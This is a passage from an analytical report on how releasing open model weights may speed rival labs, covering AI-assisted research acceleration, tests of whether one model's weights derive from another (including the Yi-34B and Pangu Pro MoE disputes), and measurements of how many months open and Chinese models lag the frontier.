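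The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited the agents with helping to produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra but still criticised the agents' research judgement.

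METR's assessment is more useful here because a lab can finish more tasks without making faster progress. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

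These numbers are a poor guide to how much a release would help a rival. Anthropic was using unreleased models and had computing resources that few others have. The rival would also have other models, so it would gain only from the released model's advantage over the best of those. Still, a release that raised a rival's overall pace even modestly could save it more time on distant goals than skipping a single training run would.

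### Why a lab short of chips gains less

Research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

g ∝ √(L × E),

where g is the rate at which a lab improves its methods, L the amount of research labour and E the computation available for experiments. If E stays the same, tripling g takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also notes that better methods are only one source of progress. Effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows with the supply of chips too. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI would need to multiply Anthropic's research labour by about ten to produce the doubling that METR observed.

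A chip that is running agents can't run an experiment at the same time. Let a be the amount of work agents could do if they had all the lab's chips, as a multiple of what the human staff do. With the best division of chips between agents and experiments, Cotra's formula implies that the agents speed up the improvement of methods by a factor of

(1 + a) / (2√a), if a is greater than 1.

Suppose one lab's agents could do forty times the work of its staff if they had all its chips, so a is 40. The lab does best to give them just under half of the chips, and its methods then improve 3.2 times as fast as they would without agents. A second lab has the same staff and a tenth of the chips, so a is 4. It does best to give its agents three-eighths of its chips, and its methods then improve only 1.25 times as fast. If a is 1 or less, a lab does best to run no agents. The numbers are invented, and real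 agents don't simply add to human labour as this calculation assumes, but the same free model can clearly be worth far more to the lab with more chips.

Kimi K3 gives an idea of the hardware needed to run a large open model. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them takes at least twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). The cloud company Hyperstack explains that this is because K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. The model can also run on fewer chips, and vLLM calls eight of Nvidia's B300s the easiest set-up. Labs that can't buy the newest chips need a larger number of older ones. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3*, a guide to serving the model, lists 16 of its GB200 chips or 32 of the older H200s for one copy.

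Sixty-four chips are not much of an obstacle for a leading lab. Tencent Tech believes that Moonshot has several thousand chips of roughly the H100's generation, and if it has 3,000, 64 would be about 2 per cent of them. One copy of a model can also serve many agents at once. But a single copy set up as Moonshot recommends would take a quarter of the chips at a lab with 256. Commey allows for this by starting to count time for a release like K3 only when the actor also has what it needs to use the model. In the formula for A, the lab with 256 chips has a longer delay ℓ than a leading lab.

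Using agents throughout a lab takes far more compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, a lab with a hundred researchers would use about $88 million worth a year. A lab with downloaded weights wouldn't pay list prices, but it would have to get enough chips to run the agents.

### When a free model slows a rival down

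A lab may also stop training its own models when a good free one is available. A company that sells chatbots to banks may find it cheaper to fine-tune someone else's model and lay off its pretraining team. Suppose this saves it two months on each of two successive models. If the supply of foreign weights then stops, and the company needs nine months to rebuild its team, it ends up five months behind where it would have been.

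01.AI may have stopped training models because of competition from free ones, but this is poorly documented. The news list on its Yi page ends in July 2024 and shows no new models after May, but the company could have kept training models without publishing them. Even if free models did drive it out, they may have been Chinese, since DeepSeek published V2 that same May.

When a company stops pretraining its own models, its engineers and chips may go to a stronger lab, which could advance the country's best models, so the country does not always lose. The loss would be serious if the country's leading labs stopped pretraining, but China's leading labs have not done so.

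Free models also take revenue from labs that sell access to theirs. Kevin Xu argues that this was a main purpose of Llama, because Meta was behind and open release is a proven way to erode a leader's advantage. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) reported that K3 put similar pressure on American companies by undercutting them on price. The developer of a free model also shares the income from it, because any hosting company can serve the same weights. Zhang concludes that the companies that sell computing power benefit most from K3.

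An American open model could hurt Chinese labs in the same way if Chinese cloud companies served it cheaply. The harm would depend on whether those labs were short of customers. In July 2026, Moonshot had too few chips to take new subscribers, so it would have lost few sales to the open model. A lab with idle capacity would lose more sales and have less to spend on its next model.

The table sets these effects beside the direct uses of weights and outputs.

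| Channel | What it supplies | Who gains most | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining and pruning | Much of the computation behind a similar or smaller model | Labs that are behind the release and short of chips | Weights related to the original's, though long training blurs the link |
| Fine-tuning | A working product | Organisations that want to use a model, not develop one | Nearly the same weights, in the same design |
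| Distillation | Worked answers or token probabilities | Labs entering a field where they are far behind | Sometimes the teacher's habits or mistakes; no copied weights |
| Design choices and settings | Methods that make later runs cheaper | Labs that can afford large runs of their own | A similar configuration; citations in technical reports |
| Shared software | Tools that work from the first day | Small teams; labs on less common chips | Shared code and file formats |
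| Proof of feasibility | Confidence to commit money and staff | Labs that are still choosing between methods | Shifts in budgets and launch dates; nothing in the model |
| Research labour | Code, experiments and test problems | Labs with plenty of chips but no comparable model | Usually only the lab's internal records |
| Discouragement | Nothing; it removes revenue and reasons to train | Companies that build on free models; labs that train their own lose | Fewer new models; staff who leave |

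## Testing whether a rival's model derives from the release

People who say that a Chinese model "came from" Llama may mean that its developer kept training Meta's weights, or only that it used the same design. Outsiders can investigate a model's lineage (whether and in what sense it derives from another model) using evidence that ranges from the developer's own account to statistical tests on the weights.

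### Statements and licences

A developer's admission is usually reliable. Meta said it made its two smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and researchers later confirmed this from the weights. Licences encourage such admissions. Since Llama 3, for example, Meta has required anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to put "Llama" in the model's name.

A denial is much weaker evidence than an admission, because a company that ignored the release's licence has a reason to deny using the release. Silence is weak evidence too, since many technical reports omit where the starting weights came from. The next step is therefore to examine the model's files.

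### The dispute over Yi-34B

01.AI, a startup founded by Kai-Fu Lee, published Yi-34B on 6 November 2023. Within days Eric Hartford, a researcher at the AI company Convai, asked 01.AI to rename two of the model's tensors, the named blocks that hold its weights. Software written for Llama finds tensors by name, so it couldn't load Yi. Another user in the thread reported that "input_layernorm" had become "ln1" and "post_attention_layernorm" had become "ln2", and could find no other change to Llama's architecture. A user called chargoddard then posted *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy with the standard names, which loaded in ordinary Llama software.

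The renaming looked like concealment to some. According to TechNode (2023), Richard Lin of 01.AI replied that the team had needed the new names for experiments during training and had not switched them back before release, and he promised to restore the Llama names. The South China Morning Post reported that the company called it an oversight, in *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*. Hartford told the newspaper that sharing architectures was normal and that models with the same architecture could have completely different training data.

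In February 2024 the New York Times cited Yi as an example in an article arguing that China's AI industry depended on American technology. The newspaper wrote that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the company had built on it by training the system with new data. A reader would take this to mean continued pretraining. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face thread, which concerned names and structure and did not show that 01.AI had used Meta's weights.

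EleutherAI added that Meta had not invented the structure either. Llama 2 differs from the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in a few components that other groups had already published.

| Component | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Controls which signals pass through a layer | Noam Shazeer at Google Brain, 2020 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Track how far apart two tokens are | Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
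| Pre-normalisation | Rescales signals before each operation, which steadies training | Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Grouped-query attention | Makes the model cheaper to run | Google Research, 2023, extending Shazeer's work of 2019 |

Meta also withheld what a competitor would have needed most. It said almost nothing about its training data and did not publish the software it used to train Llama from scratch. 01.AI had to build its own English and Chinese dataset and its own training infrastructure.

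EleutherAI's reply refutes the claim that Llama gave 01.AI access to a secret design, but Llama may still have saved the company time. Although anyone could read about the four components, Meta had shown that they worked well together in a large model, and 01.AI acknowledged the help.

### Comparing the configuration files

The dimensions in a model's configuration file show whether another model's weights would fit it. The figures below come from the files that Meta and 01.AI published. Width is the number of values that represent each token as it passes through the layers.

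| Model | Layers | Width | Hidden units per layer | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33B | 60 | 6,656 | 17,920 | 32,000 |
| Code Llama 34B | 48 | 8,192 | 22,016 | 32,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 32,000 |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 7,168 | 20,480 | 64,000 |

No Llama model available at the time had Yi-34B's width of 7,168, so 01.AI could not have loaded Meta's weights unchanged and continued training. It would have had to widen the 33-billion-weight Llama or cut down one of the larger models. Both are possible, but there is no evidence that 01.AI did either, and the company says it started from random weights.

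The vocabulary is weaker evidence, because a different vocabulary doesn't rule out reuse. Cui and colleagues, for example, extended Llama's vocabulary but kept its other weights.

Matching dimensions don't prove reuse either. The smaller Yi-6B has the same number of layers, width and number of hidden units as the 7-billion-weight Llama, although its attention layers differ. Many developers copy these dimensions because existing software runs them well. The configuration files therefore rule out direct reuse for Yi-34B but not for Yi-6B. Only comparing Yi-6B's weights with Llama's could show whether it reused them.

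### Similar answers

When a rival keeps its weights private, outsiders can compare only the model's outputs, which are sometimes enough to show copying. In 2024 the developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese model, showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied their work. Llama3-V could read the same rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and very few models would learn that skill by chance.

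Similar output is a poor guide to whether one model derives from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token. Llama 2 was closer to the first Llama than to Code Llama, even though Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2 and had trained Llama 2 itself from new random weights. Specialised training had made Code Llama less like Llama 2, while the first Llama and Llama 2 were alike because their general training was similar.

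Distillation can make a model's outputs resemble another's even when its weights do not descend from that model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that distillation made a student model agree with its teacher more often, but the student's weight-ancestry score was only about 0.002, while true descendants score near 1. Similar outputs may mean that a lab copied the weights, trained on the other model's answers or used much of the same text.

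There is a more rigorous test on outputs, but few people can run it. It relies on a model's tendency to remember text from late in its training better than earlier text. If a suspect model's outputs follow the order of another model's training data, the two are probably related. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), the tester needs the other model's training data, which most developers keep private, and either a lot of text from the suspect model or enough compute to retrain several models. Meta could run such a test on a Chinese model, but an outside researcher could not.

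### A statistical test on the weights

If both sets of weights are public, much stronger tests are possible. Zhu and colleagues developed one that relies on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Each layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama has 11,008 of these units, and each unit has a row of 4,096 input weights. Anyone can shuffle the units, along with their connections to the rest of the network, without changing the model's answers.

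If two labs start from separate random weights, unit 1 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the other than to resemble unit 7,000. But if one lab starts from the other's weights, the units normally keep their positions, however much their weights change.

The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Two models can be independent in this sense even if they share training data or one was trained on the other's answers.

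1. Take the same layer from both models and compare every unit's row of weights in one with every unit's row in the other. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and 0 for rows at right angles.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with a different unit in the second, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Let π(i) be the position of the unit paired with unit i.
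3. Measure how well the positions agree, using Spearman's rank correlation:

   r = 1 − 6 × Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h × (h² − 1)),

   where h is the number of units. If every unit's partner has the same position, r is 1. If the pairing is random, r is close to 0.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent. Then combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

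The test is extremely sensitive for large models. With 11,008 units in a layer, a correlation of only 0.05 would arise by chance less than one time in ten million, and the 7-billion-weight Llama has 32 such layers.

The tester sets the rate of false alarms by choosing a p-value threshold. For two models trained from separate random weights, all p-values are equally likely, so a threshold of 0.001 wrongly flags one such pair in a thousand. This holds whatever data the models trained on, provided that the training method treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models on the same data from different random weights. After 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.82, so the test did not flag the pair despite their shared data.

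Only experiments can show how often the test misses a real relationship. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama, and it identified all 69 related pairs. When they compared Llama 2 with four of its descendants, every p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer's number format. Four unrelated models gave values between 0.16 and 0.60. The descendants included Llemma, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used for Llama 2.

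No misses in 69 pairs is a good result, but many of those pairs involve the same few parent models, so they are not 69 independent trials. None of the developers had tried to hide where their models came from.

### How to defeat the test

A lab that wants to hide its use of another model can shuffle the hidden units after training. The model's answers stay the same, but its hidden units no longer line up with those of the original, so the p-value is no longer low enough to suggest that one model derives from the other. The basic test also requires both models to have the same architecture, so it doesn't work on a pruned model.

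Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for these cases. Each hidden unit in a Llama-type model has two sets of input weights, and anyone who shuffles one set across units must shuffle the other the same way or the model stops working. The second version pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree, as they do in related models even after shuffling.

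The researchers then tried to defeat the test using Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2. One layer at a time, they replaced its feed-forward blocks, which contain the hidden units, with blocks twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still found the relationship to Llama 2 in all 32 layers. It also identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. This version of the test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, although its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were as expected. Neither version shows which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

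Newer studies support the general approach but disagree about how well it survives long retraining. In *Training Leaves Traces*, all the weight-based methods separated related from unrelated models perfectly when nobody had altered the weights afterwards. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) argues that existing methods become unreliable when a lab continues training a model on very different text, because many of them measure how similar the training data were. Even without copying, models with the same architecture tend to develop weights with a similar overall structure, according to research cited in *Who Built This Model?* (2026). A raw similarity score therefore means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

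### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

This problem was central to a dispute over two Chinese models. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to create the experts of a larger one, then continuing training.

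Yoon, Chun and colleagues made the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). They calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread, for each of the four main weight matrices in every attention layer. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

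These figures are suggestive but weak evidence on their own. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each correlation compares only 48 pairs of numbers, whereas the test by Zhu and colleagues compares thousands of units in every layer. Models within the Qwen family had correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. The comparison covered only twelve models and did not establish how often unrelated models would reach 0.927. The method did detect one known case of upcycling, a Qwen model that Alibaba had made from a smaller one.

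The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. This is even weaker evidence, because open-source licences commonly require such notices and code doesn't contain trained weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code but said it had followed the licences and marked the components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The HonestAGI analysis was removed from GitHub, but copies survived.

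*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University, presented a much stronger test in August. It compared Pangu's and Qwen's embedding tables, which hold one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The two models have different vocabularies but share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best turned one model's rows for those tokens into the other's. This rotation should be random if the models are unrelated, but close to a reordering of the columns, or to no change at all, if they are related.

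Zhang scored how close the rotation came to a reordering. The maximum score is the width of the model, n, which is 5,120 here, and for a score of c the p-value is roughly

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n! accounts for the method picking the best of all possible reorderings. By this formula, a score of about 280 would pass Zhang's threshold of 2 × 10⁻²³. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. That p-value shouldn't be read literally, because the formula assumes perfect arithmetic and ideally random weights. Zhang warned that numerical errors could halve the score in a bad case, but half of 3,862 is still almost seven times 280. The two models' attention layers and feed-forward blocks also matched.

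Zhang also tested pairs that should not match. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed no significant relationship, although REEF, an older method that compares models' internal activity, gave some of their layers similarity scores above 0.8. In a controlled experiment, Zhang trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starts and two datasets. The test linked models that shared a random start but not those that shared only data.

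Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses Qwen's weights, and the evidence is very strong. Huawei's point about open-source code does not explain that evidence, because using the same code would not make the trained weights match.

### From lineage to months

Even if Huawei started from Qwen, it could have saved anywhere from no time to several months. Pangu Pro MoE uses about 16 billion of its weights on each token, and Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, that takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 116 days on the thousand A100 chips of the earlier example. If Qwen's weights let Huawei reach the same result with a tenth of the training, it saved 104 days. It saved none of that computation if it trained on all 13 trillion tokens after copying the weights, though it may have got a better model. The weight tests can't distinguish these cases, because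 they detect a common origin whether the retraining was short or long. Estimating the time saved would require knowing how many tokens Huawei processed after the copying, how many chips it used, and roughly how well its team could have trained a model alone.

Huawei appears to have used another Chinese company's weights, so the case is not direct evidence of how much American releases helped China. It does show that even a large company with its own chips and researchers may find another lab's weights worth using.

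A negative result also supports only a narrow conclusion. Zhang found no link between Llama 3.1 8B and either Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 8B, which is good evidence that Alibaba did not build those two models from that release. Llama 2 would need its own comparison. The result also does not exclude other ways of learning from a release, which matter more for the wider record of Chinese models after Llama. For example, Zhang found no shared weights between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, even though Moonshot had reused DeepSeek-V3's architecture.

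## Measuring how long rivals take to match a model

Comparing model weights can't show how much time a release saved, so an estimate in months has to start from dates. The best-documented dates are when rivals matched earlier models. These give the lag (how long rivals took to match a model), which differs from the acceleration (how much sooner an open release let them do it).

### The procedure

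Measuring a lag takes four steps.

1. Choose a measure of capability, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks).
2. Find the date on which the leader's models first reached a given score.
3. Find the first rival model to reach the same score.
4. Subtract the first date from the second.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 reached several scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. The lag on those scores was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

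*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, reports about 110 such measurements on 17 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model crossing it. Few benchmarks cover every major model, so the first model on record to cross a threshold may not be the first that could have. The team dropped a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the result much, which leaves room for judgement. The first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky, scoring a little above its true ability. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky, which makes the lag look longer.

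The result also depends on what counts as a match. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, in December 2020. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so an outsider would have measured about 18 months. Outside researchers waited 23 months for the weights of an equally good model, Meta's OPT-175B. China took at most about 27 months to reach GPT-3's level, because GLM-130B, which Rethink Priorities judged probably better than GPT-3, appeared in August 2022.

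### From index points to months

A single benchmark covers few skills and soon becomes too easy, so researchers combine many benchmarks into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method from exam statistics. It assumes that each model has one overall capability, θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, a. The model's score on the benchmark should then be close to

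score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates all the capability and difficulty values together, so a model can have an index score even if it has not been tested on every benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Since April 2024 the best models have gained about 15 points a year, which gives a simple conversion:

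lag in months = 12 × gap in points / 15.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January. This formula converts that gap to a lag of 6.4 months, but Epoch gave the lag as four months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as a match. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having caught up. An open model can therefore count as matching a closed one that is probably somewhat better. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to exceed the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. The remaining 0.4 months is small enough to come from rounding and the uneven pace of releases.

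The measured lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, depends on the method. It was 6.1 points behind that day's leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, and the formula converts that gap to 4.9 months. The strict rule gives 5.0 months, counted from 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score above 151.6. The looser rule gives 2.4 months if it counts K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, because the lag then starts on 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2 Pro.

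The looser rule also gives a shorter lag when scores are less certain, because wide error margins make it harder to show that the closed model is better. The strict figure is therefore safer for estimating a lag.

Converting a gap in points to months depends on how fast the leader is improving. An 8-point gap is just over six months at 15 points a year, the average for the whole frontier, but less than four months at 25 points a year, one estimate of Anthropic's recent pace. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks to its index. In October 2025, Epoch described the average gap between open and closed models as around 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In later versions of the index, those two models are about three points apart.

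Epoch AI used a different rule when it compared American and Chinese models, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. That one-point margin can change the measured lag a lot. In Epoch's 2026 data, o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scores 147.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of it in December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, after nearly nine and a half months.

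### What the tests cover

Developers can make their models look better than they are by training them for well-known benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) checked DeepSeek V4 Pro for this soon after its release in April 2026. V4 looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but on CAISI's own tests it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old.

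CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks in advance, and most of the difference came from three of them. V4 scored 97 per cent to GPT-5.5's 100 on a mathematics test, and 74 to 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The three with much larger gaps were PortBench, an unpublished programming test (44 to 78), a set of abstract puzzles (46 to 79) and a set of hacking challenges (32 to 71). Training for familiar tests could explain why V4 did so much better on SWE-Bench Verified than on PortBench, but it can't explain all the results, because the hacking benchmark is also public.

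Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. It placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of between three weeks and two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42 on PortBench, well below the 60 scored by Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named.

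The WeirdML team found the same pattern across many developers, with open models roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. But some of that difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access could make closed models look better. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled and reproduced some of the developers' own scores.

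The lag also varies by skill, and Kimi K3 is an extreme case. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, K3 beat the leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China therefore had no lag in that skill. But on FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

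K3's overall lag therefore depends on how an index weights such skills. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. One comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, and gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, which covers more mathematics and reasoning. The shorter figure in each range counts from the release of the American model scoring just above K3, and the longer from the release of the one just below.

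Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3's results led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute to write that China had caught up. His claim fairly describes K3's coding but not its general ability.

Older comparisons disagree even more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. On ECI, a Chinese model had already passed the much stronger GPT-4 in May 2024. By SemiAnalysis's measure, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release.

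Cybersecurity has its own estimates because governments worry about it most. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on multi-step simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it ran fewer of them, and because a model may stall by losing track of a long task rather than for lack of hacking skill. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

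In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, better than GLM-5.2's 11 but well short of the 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes did not convert this gap into months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's cybersecurity index and trailed closed models by six to seven months. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

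### Which dates to use

Labs release models at irregular intervals, and one release can suddenly change the apparent lag. Chinese labs published no flagship models for more than two months in the late summer and autumn of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic released several. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to She Zongming's *After Two Quiet Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?* (2026), Artificial Analysis said the model's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

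The measured lag also depends on the end date chosen, as K3.1 Pro shows. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, which implies a starting date of 1 September. But Moonshot had offered the model as a hosted service since 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counted from 1 September, the lag was 52 days at the hosted launch and 64 days on the date promised for the weights.

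The three numbers are useful for different purposes. A Chinese lab had the capability by 23 October at the latest, so 52 days is the best of the three for the US–China lag. People who needed the weights had to wait until Moonshot published them, so 64 days is better for the open–closed lag. The 93-day figure is the age of the best open model's capability in early December.

That last kind of figure grows by a day every day until the next release. If a rival is L months behind at each launch and launches a model every P months, its average lag over time is

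L + P/2.

Moonshot launched K3 and K3.1 Pro 99 days apart. If each was 50 days behind at launch, the average lag between the launches would be about 100 days, because the lag grows by a day each day until the next launch. Epoch's figures are daily averages of this kind, so they tend to be longer than the time a rival takes to match a particular model.

Labs also use models internally before they release them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had access to a version from 24 February, six weeks earlier. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model made from Mythos, came out on 9 June. If h(leader) and h(rival) are the times each side waits before releasing a finished model, then

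true lag = measured lag + h(leader) − h(rival).

The gap between public release dates matches the true lag if both labs wait equally long before releasing their models. But if an American lab holds a model for three and a half months and a Chinese lab releases its model after two weeks, the public dates understate the lag by three months. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab waited. scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because the legal position was uncertain, but had no dates to support this.

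### Looking back and looking ahead

The figures so far are mostly backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader had the rival's present capability. Someone deciding whether to publish a new leading model needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long the rival will take to match that model. The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has recently made a large jump.

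By scaling01's estimates, Moonshot's K3 scored about 155.5 on ECI, 5.5 points below Mythos Preview's score of about 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need another 4.8 months to close the gap. Adding the 3.3 months between the two releases gives a forward-looking lag of 8.1 months. scaling01 got 8.6 months by fitting a trend line to Moonshot's earlier models, and 11 months by fitting one to the best Chinese models from all labs. Both are well above K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

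Counting only completed catch-ups can also make the forward-looking lag look too short, because it leaves out everything that rivals haven't matched yet. Epoch compared American and Chinese models using data to December 2025 and noted that no Chinese model had passed o3 after eight months. A list of completed catch-ups would have omitted o3. The WeirdML team avoids this problem by dating each lag to when the open model caught up, which makes recent backward-looking lags comparable with older ones.

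Extrapolating a shrinking gap to zero is riskier still. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used a chart of Artificial Analysis scores to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka calculated that the best open model that day was 93 days behind.

### The record

The table lists the main estimates in date order. When a lag is for a single model, the date is usually when that model was released, but for Gopher it is when DeepMind produced the model. The last three rows give the date of the estimate. "Both" means that the rival model was Chinese and had open weights, while the model it matched was American and closed.

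| Date | Comparison | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | GPT-3 to Gopher, both Western and closed | Overall performance | 7 | Rethink Priorities |
| May 2022 | Open–closed: GPT-3 to OPT-175B | Overall performance | 23 | Rethink Priorities |
| May 2024 | US–China: first Chinese model past GPT-4 | ECI | 14 | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | Both: GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 | Four benchmarks | 7.5 | SemiAnalysis |
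| January 2025 | Both: o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1 | Several benchmarks | 4.3 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| January to September 2025 | Open–closed | Cybersecurity | 6–10 | AISI |
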